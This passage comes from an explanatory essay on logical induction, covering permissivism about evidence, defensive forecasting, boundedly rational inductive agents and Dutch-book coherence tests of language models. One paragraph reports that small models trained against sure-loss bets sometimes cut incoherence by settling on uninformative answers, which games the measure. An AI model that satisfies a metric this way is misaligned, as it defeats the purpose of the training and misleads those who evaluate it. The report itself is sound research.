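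Requiring a method to work for every deductive process still doesn't single out one procedure. LIA meets this requirement even if you reorder its traders or change their weights. Eisenstat's extra trader, which pulls the price of an independent sentence towards a chosen target, causes trouble if a process settles that sentence. But the method can then switch the trader off, since the trader has traded on only finitely many days by that point. Two universal methods can therefore end up assigning probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

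### Does evidence fix one rational belief?

Epistemologists have a similar dispute about evidence in general. In 2005 Roger White defended *uniqueness*, the view that a person's total evidence allows only one rational attitude toward any claim. His opponents are called *permissivists*. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, hold that people can use different but equally rational methods and so reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

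In an earlier draft, *Plausible Permissivism*, they separate three claims that philosophers often run together. Stated for degrees of belief, they are:

- The evidence supports a proposition to one exact degree.
- The evidence justifies one exact degree of belief in it.
- A rational person with that evidence may have only that degree of belief.

Someone can accept the first two and reject the last, because it is too much to expect people to work out the exact degree to many decimal places.

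A defender of uniqueness could use this leeway to explain some of the disagreement between inductors. The axioms of arithmetic determine the 87,653rd digit of π. If one inductor assigns a probability of 0.1 today to that digit being 7 and another assigns 0.3, both are approximating a single correct answer that neither has had time to compute. But this explanation fails for the consistency of Peano arithmetic, where the axioms imply neither answer and the two inductors' probabilities never converge to the same value.

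Titelbaum and Kopec reject all three claims, except where the evidence proves or refutes the proposition. In other cases, they argue, evidence supports a belief only relative to a person's standards for weighing evidence. In Bayesian terms, those standards are the probabilities she would assign before she had any evidence. In LIA, the order and weights of the traders play much the same role.

A common objection to allowing more than one rational standard is that it lets in absurd ones. Patrick Suppes imagined a man who has bought grapes at a shop fifteen times and never got rotten ones, yet thinks the probability of getting rotten grapes next time is two thirds. Titelbaum and Kopec answer that you can rule out such standards as unreasonable and still allow more than one. The logical induction criterion is a precise example of such a position. It excludes reasoners who never learn from what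 the deductive process lists, but infinitely many others meet it.

*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* mentions two other replies from defenders of uniqueness that apply here. One is that the single rational attitude is imprecise and includes both disputed opinions. For the consistency of Peano arithmetic, it would have to include every fraction between 0 and 1, because each is the limit belief of some inductor. That is close to having no opinion at all, which gives a reasoner no price at which to bet, though it may be the right attitude to a question the axioms leave open.

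The other reply is that one of the two has made a mistake. To say which one, you need a standard beyond resistance to exploitation, such as a privileged order for the traders. Titelbaum argued in 2010 that standards of this kind face a general difficulty. Any single relation of support that goes beyond deduction must favour some predicates over others, such as "green" over "grue" (green if first observed before some date, and otherwise blue). You can't learn from experience which predicates to favour, because you need to know that before you can tell what your experience supports. An inductor would have the same trouble learning which order of traders it should have started with.

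The theorems about inductors show that the betting argument doesn't lead to uniqueness, even in this stronger form, which requires learning as well as coherence. They don't refute uniqueness, because its defenders can deny that resisting exploitation is enough for rational belief. Two inductors also can't always settle a disagreement by averaging their probabilities, since *The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex* shows that a trader may be able to exploit the average.

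### Defensive forecasting

Other theories also define good reasoning by a test that many methods can pass. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, describes a game about a series of yes-or-no events. Each day, Skeptic announces how many tickets he will buy at each possible price, and that number must change continuously with the price. Forecaster then names a price, which is her probability for the event, and Reality decides whether the event happens.

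Forecaster can provably prevent Skeptic's capital from ever growing, whatever Reality does. She names a price at which Skeptic's order can't make a profit, as MarketMaker does when pricing a single sentence. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the idea back to Levin.

The theory also has its own version of the liar sentence, Philip Dawid's example of an event that happens exactly when the forecast for it is below 50%. Vovk and colleagues explain that a forecaster who uses their method will give forecasts that get ever closer to 50%. Nobody who sees the forecasts only to a finite precision will be able to show that they are biased.

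The quality of the forecasts depends on which Skeptic the forecaster defends against. If Skeptic only tests whether forecasts match outcomes on average, the forecaster can pass by predicting 100% whenever events have so far happened more often than she forecast, and 0% whenever they have happened less often. The sum of her forecasts then never differs from the number of events that happened by more than one, but the forecasts are useless. A more demanding Skeptic checks each level of confidence separately, so events to which the forecaster gave about 70% must happen about 70% of the time.

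Vovk and colleagues compared a defensive method, built against this kind of Skeptic, with Laplace's rule, whose forecast is roughly the share of ones so far. They tested both on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. The two sets of forecasts were almost indistinguishable on the random bits. Once the zeros began, the defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly, while Laplace's rule would still give a one a probability of about 25% after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, the defensive forecasts rose again but paused around 50%.

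Perdomo and Recht's *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys this family of methods, which it describes as making predictions by correcting past mistakes. It shows that the same approach achieves many kinds of calibration. It also connects the approach with *outcome indistinguishability*, a standard from computer science under which no test in a given class can tell the real outcomes from ones generated using the forecasts.

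In these games Reality announces each outcome before the next forecast, so every question is settled. Skeptic's capital is money he has actually won, as in Demski's weak criterion.

### Forecasting with incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) starts from the idea that a world too complicated to predict in full may still have simple features. Suppose bits arrive in pairs, and the second bit of each pair always copies the first. The first bits may follow no pattern, but a good forecaster should still learn the copying rule.

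Kosoy calls a partial description like this an *incomplete model*. Formally, it is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members. The copying rule is the set of all distributions in which the second bit equals the first with certainty. Another of her models contains every distribution in which each of three possible observations always has a probability of at least 0.1. It fits anything seen through a sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time.

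Her main theorem is that for any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, some forecaster learns every true model on the list. More exactly, if the distribution behind the observations belongs to one of these sets, then with probability 1 the distance between the forecasts and that set (updated for the observations so far) shrinks to zero. The proof adapts LIA's method of setting prices against all the traders at once. Unlike Garrabrant and colleagues, she works with random observations instead of theorems and leaves computing time out of the analysis.

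Two forecasters can both satisfy this guarantee and permanently disagree about the first bit of each pair, since the copying rule allows any probability for that bit. In this case, though, the average of their forecasts also satisfies the guarantee. The sets are convex, so if both forecasters approach a set, their average does too.

### Rational choices instead of rational beliefs

Oesterheld and colleagues apply the same approach to decisions. Each day an agent faces a finite list of options, picks one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also estimates the reward it will get. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option each day and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, for a given set of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

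- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and its record on those tests (rewards minus promises) must fall without limit along the days when the agent rejects it.

Suppose that each day the agent can either bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise, or take a guaranteed reward x, which varies from day to day. The hypothesis "take x, and promise x" always delivers the reward it promises, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and its estimates must be at least x from some day on. If the agent can't predict the digits, "bet on the digit, and promise 0.49" does better than it promises on average, so the estimates must also be at least 0.49. The same holds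 for any promise below one half. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it has to earn the larger of x and one half. It can do that only by betting on the digit when x is below one half and taking x when it is above, on all but a vanishing share of days.

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues hold a daily auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small daily allowance, such as 1/(n × i<sup>2</sup>) for hypothesis i on day n. The allowances for each hypothesis add up to infinity over time, so it can always bid again eventually, but the total paid out per day shrinks to zero. Other allowance schedules also work and give different agents, as with the weights in LIA.

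The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Except in trivial cases, the same amount isn't enough, just as a logical inductor needs more time than its traders.

Two further theorems apply to every BRIA that covers all the efficient hypotheses. If an efficient program can identify an option that guarantees some reward each day, the agent earns at least that much on average. If an option's rewards look random to any program with the agent's computing time, the agent earns at least their mean. The first theorem solves the simple case in which Garrabrant's agent took five dollars instead of ten forever. The hypothesis that recommends taking the ten and predicts a utility of 1 is correct whenever the agent tries it, so a BRIA must learn to take the ten.

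It does this without having to choose at random, and Oesterheld and colleagues think a theory of rationality should not require random choices. They conjecture that one could build BRIAs from logical inductors that choose partly at random. They leave open whether a modified BRIA criterion could also imply the coherence that logical inductors have.

The BRIA criterion allows many different outcomes when two such agents play a game against each other. Each player has a highest payoff she can guarantee herself with a single fixed move, whatever the other does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their guaranteed payoffs on average, there are two BRIAs whose play settles arbitrarily close to it.

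Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Two BRIAs can settle on cooperating almost every day, because this earns each of them 2/3, which is more than the 1/3 that defecting guarantees. Each tries to maximise only today's reward, so their cooperation doesn't come from fear of later punishment, as it does in the familiar result.

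Cooperation can last because the criterion doesn't specify when an agent tests a tempting hypothesis. Suppose both agents test "defect, and promise 0.9" on the same rare days. Both then defect and get 1/3 each, so the hypothesis looks worse with every test, although defecting would have earned 1 on any ordinary day.

Two other BRIAs can defect on 99% of days and cooperate on the rest, earning slightly more than 1/3 each. Both pairs meet the criterion in the same game, but the cooperating pair earns about twice as much forever.

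## How far the criterion applies to real AI systems

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". But people use language models to estimate probabilities, and several researchers have tested these models by calculating how much a bettor could win against their answers. These tests look a lot like the criterion. How much we can learn about such systems from the criterion depends partly on what the tests measure and partly on older objections to the criterion itself.

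### Guarantees without dates

Observing a system can't tell you whether it meets the criterion, because no finite record of prices can settle whether a market does. For example, a market that used a language model's answers as its prices for the next ten years and LIA's prices from then on would meet the criterion.

A language model that answered forever with fixed weights would fail the logical induction criterion. If it gave each claim the same probability every day, it would be a constant market, and no constant market meets the criterion. Letting it reason for longer each day would change its answers, but over Peano arithmetic it would still fail unless its daily reasoning time eventually outgrew every polynomial, because traders could otherwise predict its probabilities. Nobody will run a model forever, so this failure is little evidence of how well any model reasons.

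Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days those prices take to approach their limits, but they leave it as an open problem. They prove, as described earlier, that no program can compute for every theorem a day by which its price will have settled near $1.

That result also applies to much simpler reasoners, so it is less damaging than it sounds. One example is someone who prices every sentence at $0 until she finds a proof of it, and at $1 from then on. By the same argument, no program can compute her deadlines. The same limitation applies to any computable method that ends up nearly certain of every theorem and of nothing else.

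A particular algorithm can still have finite guarantees. Suppose φ has appeared in the deductive process, and the kth trader on LIA's list buys one share of it every day. The trader can't lose money, so Budgeter never scales down its orders, and the proof that LIA works shows that the trader's total gain is less than 3 × 2<sup>k+1</sup> dollars (using the copy with a $1 budget). Each day on which φ costs 90 cents or less adds at least 10 cents to that gain, so there must be fewer than 30 × 2<sup>k+1</sup> such days after the trader starts. If k is 10, the limit is 61,440 days.

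Most traders come much later than tenth. If LIA lists them roughly by the length of their programs, the programs of up to 100 bits (about a dozen characters) fill some 10<sup>30</sup> places. For the trader in place 10<sup>30</sup>, the limit on the number of bad days has about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> digits. The limit is this large mostly because the weights halve at every place. The proof also works if 1/(k(k + 1)) replaces the factor 2<sup>−k</sup> in the weights, which lowers the limit to about 6 × 10<sup>61</sup> days, still far more than the universe's age of about 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> days.

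These are upper limits, and the real delay may be far shorter because a trader higher up the list may correct the price first. But an engineer can't use limits this large to predict how a system will behave next year.

### Guarding against every efficient trader

Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "abysmal". LIA adds a trader every day, can never permanently drop one, and must find prices that account for all of them at once. With only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10<sup>40</sup> possible price lists, and checking one can mean going through a million combinations of true and false.

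Some critics think the criterion is at fault as well as the algorithm, because it requires inductors to learn things that no sensible reasoner would bother with. One example is the sequence of claims "the nth binary digit of π is a 1", one for each day. The digits look random, so a sensible reasoner would put the probability at one half and compute a digit only when she needed it. But a logical inductor must eventually price the nth claim near $1 or $0 on day n.

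This is true, but it doesn't follow directly from provability induction, the guarantee about theorems that an efficient program can write out, because about half of these claims are false. The guarantee does apply to a different list. A program can compute the nth binary digit of π in polynomial time, so on day n it can write down whichever of "the nth digit is a 1" and "the nth digit is a 0" is true. Every sentence on this list is a theorem, so the inductor must learn to price each one near $1 on the day it appears.

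The argument doesn't extend to every computable sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example using the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three claims in their sequence are that the 3rd, 7th and 61st decimal digits of π are 7s. The fourth is about a digit whose position is too large a number to write out. A program can still write each claim quickly by naming the function, but as far as anyone knows it can't work out the digit in time, so provability induction doesn't apply. If the digits are pseudorandom, the inductor's price approaches 10 cents, which matches the sensible reasoner's estimate.

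Even for the easy digits, the demand is milder than it first appears. Over Peano arithmetic, an inductor already needs more than polynomial time to compute its prices, so on a late day, computing one more digit of π adds little work. But the inductor must also account for every pattern an efficient program can find, including patterns nobody will ever ask about.

One proposed remedy is to count only traders that are simple by some measure, such as Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes them), and to put the simplest first in LIA's list. The hope is that inductors would then learn patterns with short descriptions and could ignore the rest.

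A limit on length would exclude traders whose programs contain long lists of memorised facts. It wouldn't exclude the trader that computes π, because a program for the digits of π can be very short. To exclude that trader, the measure would have to count running time as well. A limit also makes the list of traders finite, but a 100-bit limit still allows about 10<sup>30</sup> programs. Existing proofs often build a complicated trader out of simpler ones, which could push it over the limit, so many known guarantees would need new proofs. If you change only the order of the list and set no limit, you get an ordinary version of LIA, which still has to learn everything.

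### Choosing what to think about

There is no obvious way to direct LIA at a single question, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Each day it runs the traders that are due and prices the sentences they trade. A reasoner who spent all her time on the conjecture and never revised her other prices would fail the criterion, even if she made excellent progress.

Logical induction was meant for reasoners with limited resources, but it doesn't cover how to decide what to use them on. This seems to me the most serious practical gap, because anyone with limited time constantly faces that decision. A mathematician with a free afternoon, for example, has to choose whether to test more even numbers, look for a proof or work on another conjecture.

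Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could make these decisions. It would use a partly trained inductor to estimate which other facts are likely to be relevant to Goldbach's conjecture, and would sometimes decide that training the inductor further was the best use of its time. They call these ideas "purely speculative".

Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded rational agents comes somewhat closer, because its agents choose between options and one could treat each possible calculation as an option. But these agents learn from a daily reward, so someone would still have to decide how much reward an afternoon's partial progress on Goldbach's conjecture should earn.

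### Why an argument supports a claim

Garrabrant and colleagues began by asking how much Zhang's theorem about gaps between primes should raise one's confidence in the twin prime conjecture. Their criterion doesn't determine the answer. When the theorem enters the deductive process, an inductor's price for the conjecture may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which traders have money. Two inductors' prices may move in opposite directions, and neither set of prices includes a reason for the change.

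In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, proposed looking for a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that would estimate a mathematical quantity from a list of arguments about it. The estimator would treat two events as independent unless an argument showed a connection between them. A new argument could raise or lower the estimate.

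A classic estimate of how common twin primes are starts by treating n and n + 2 as independent. Near one million, about 7.2% of whole numbers are prime, so both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But a prime n of that size is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 then lowers it. A prime n of that size leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, n + 2 is divisible by 3. The chance that n + 2 is not divisible by 3 therefore drops from two thirds to one half.

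| Arguments included | Estimated chance that n and n + 2 are both prime |
|---|---|
| Density of primes only | 0.52% |
| Also divisibility by 2 | 1.05% |
| Also divisibility by 3 | 0.79% |
| Also divisibility by 5 | 0.74% |
| Also divisibility by all larger primes | 0.69% |

The sum of such estimates over all n grows without limit, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. This reasoning isn't a proof, but you can see what each argument contributed, and someone who disagrees can say which step is wrong.

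An inductor can use the same reasoning, because a trader can bet according to it. If the trader bets on thousands of questions about primes and keeps winning, the inductor's prices will come to reflect the trader's method. So an inductor can learn from experience which kinds of argument work. This helps less with a single conjecture, where there may be no similar cases to learn from.

Logical inductors have an advantage over heuristic estimators in that they provably exist. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center later tried to say what properties a good heuristic estimator should have, such as being unable to predict its own errors, but in 2024 they still described the estimator as hypothetical.

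### Betting against language models

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to judge forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, generated logically related versions, asked a model each one separately, and checked its forecasts for Dutch books.

Paleka and colleagues measured the bettor's profit in a market where moving the probability of a true claim from p to q earns log q − log p dollars. If a model gives a 50% chance that a candidate will win and a 60% chance that she won't, the bettor moves the two probabilities to about 45% and 55% and gains about one cent whether or not she wins. They counted any profit of at least that size as a violation.

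They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, with ten kinds of check, five of which are in the table. The correlations are between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, so a positive number means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | What consistency requires | Violations by o1-mini, market questions | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
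|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "A and B" fits the probabilities of A and B | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" fits the probabilities of A and B | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | A, times B given A, equals "A and B" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Consistency correlated with accuracy overall, though results on some checks were almost unrelated to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that part of the correlation may exist because better models are better at both. They also tried to make GPT-4o-mini more consistent by replacing its forecasts with the ones the bettor would have moved them to. This improved its results on the checks used for the correction, but it didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks.

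In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen language models that are now old, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall within a given range. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which give 14 events when combinations are included, and asked about each event in a new session. They computed the largest profit per share traded that a bettor could guarantee.

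In one case a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges and 81.67% to the two combined. A bettor who buys a third of a share in each of the first two and sells a third of a share in the last gains about 1.1 cents, whatever happens to the stock. This profit equals the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent, which is to raise the first two and lower the last by 1.1 percentage points each.

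The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents a share against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Ranking the models by guaranteed profit still gave an order close to their ranking by accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.91). Andrews and Sarkar warn that several of the models may have been trained on data from the test period, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

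Andrews and Sarkar ran further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B. Its forecasts became more coherent when they told it how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when they instructed it to count the past returns in each range itself and start from the results. Irrelevant remarks from the user could raise the bettor's profit tenfold. Random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five runs. The incoherence almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 events in one session, so the model could answer coherently when it saw the related questions together, but it mostly failed to think of them on its own.

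### Coherence without knowledge

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, borrows the idea of a limited trader from logical induction, but limits how many claims the trader may combine in a bet. With two claims, the trader can compare a claim with its negation, or the same claim asked in two formats. With three, it can also check whether the probability of "A and B" fits the probabilities of A and B. For any fixed limit, a program can search all such bets in polynomial time. Checking for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

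Dragonevskiy tested models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their answers were nearly coherent within one question format, but bets across formats or on negations could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. Training a model against such bets cut the profit from bets on negations about a hundredfold. In half the runs, though, the model reached this by settling on uninformative answers, and Dragonevskiy had to add a penalty for poor calibration to prevent it. At 7 billion parameters, very low incoherence also tended to come with near-total confidence on most questions, and a model that is always certain can be perfectly coherent but often wrong.

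He also argues that ordinary training produces some of the incoherence. Suppose authors who assert φ write 80% of the training text in one style and 20% of the text in another, and authors who deny φ write the rest. However much data it trains on, a model that predicts this text perfectly will give φ a probability of 80% in the first style and 20% in the second. A bettor who sells a share at the first price and buys one at the second makes 60 cents whether or not φ is true.

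Whether this is a fault is debatable. Style is evidence about who wrote a text, though a user's choice of style is no evidence about φ. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty in training. It recommends testing a model within one fixed role, because it isn't clear that the model's probabilities should agree across roles. Letting them differ seems reasonable for roles such as a novelist and a weather forecaster, but is harder to defend for two wordings of the same question.

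Dragonevskiy proves that moving a set of incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent set lowers their total squared error whatever the outcome. But the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. For the three stock forecasts above, it is about 0.0004 in total, compared with an average error of around 0.2 per forecast. This may help explain why Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasts weren't noticeably more accurate, although they used a different correction method.

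### How these tests differ from the criterion

Like the criterion, these tests treat probabilities as prices and check whether a bettor can profit from them, and they can be run without knowing which claims are true. But a system can do very badly on such a test and still be a logical inductor, as LIA does. LIA prices every sentence outside the day's combined order at zero, so a bettor can buy half a share each of some φ and of "not φ" for nothing and collect 50 cents. By Andrews and Sarkar's measure, that is two and a half times as bad as Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model they tested.

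This is partly because the tests and the criterion count profits differently. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), another set of tests on language models, records only whether a Dutch book exists, since a bettor can multiply any sure profit by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar limit the stakes to compare the size of the profit between models. Under the criterion, a mistake that the reasoner makes once and then corrects doesn't count, however high the stakes.

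The tests also leave out the kind of learning that the criterion is about. Both Paleka and colleagues, and Andrews and Sarkar, ask their questions separately, so the model can't improve as answers come in. A closer test would give a system a long series of related mathematical claims, such as claims about the outputs of a slow program, and reveal each answer only after a delay. The test would show whether the system's probabilities for new claims became accurate before it had time to compute the answers, and whether a simple trader that saw those probabilities could keep making money.

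### A theory of reasoning or a design

Defenders of logical induction usually answer complaints about speed by saying that it is a theory of what good reasoning is, and that nobody should expect to run it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out. Its basic idea, to consult many experts, reward the accurate ones and penalise complexity, is common in practical machine learning. They hope that engineers will one day relate practical systems to an ideal inductor, as engineers now relate some methods of training neural networks to Bayesian inference. They also suggest extending inductors beyond mathematics, with one that predicts both the bits of a webcam image and the truth of theorems at the same time.

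Critics doubt that such connections will ever appear. They object that researchers in agent foundations, the field to which logical induction belongs, reason about idealised and immensely powerful systems and have repeatedly failed to produce testable predictions about existing ones. Defenders reply that they aim to understand agency in general, including in current systems, and that much of their work doesn't start from idealised superintelligence. As evidence, they cite findings that language models predict the output of random programs fairly well without special training, and that models trained first on such output become better at predicting text.

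These findings concern Solomonoff induction, and the person who cited them called the connection very loose. They don't test anything distinctive about logical induction, such as how traders can correct a market's inconsistencies without knowing which claims are true.

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an experiment that would take a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, and use a standard approximation method to find prices at which the traders' orders nearly balance. This is easy in a small enough case. In the earlier example, the bull's and the bear's orders balance at 60 cents. If you start at 50 cents and repeatedly add their combined order to the price, it is within a cent of 60 after five steps. With thousands of traders and sentences, the same procedure might cycle forever or settle on poor prices. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is an empirical question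 whether a market like this would learn logical patterns better than an ordinary combination of experts.
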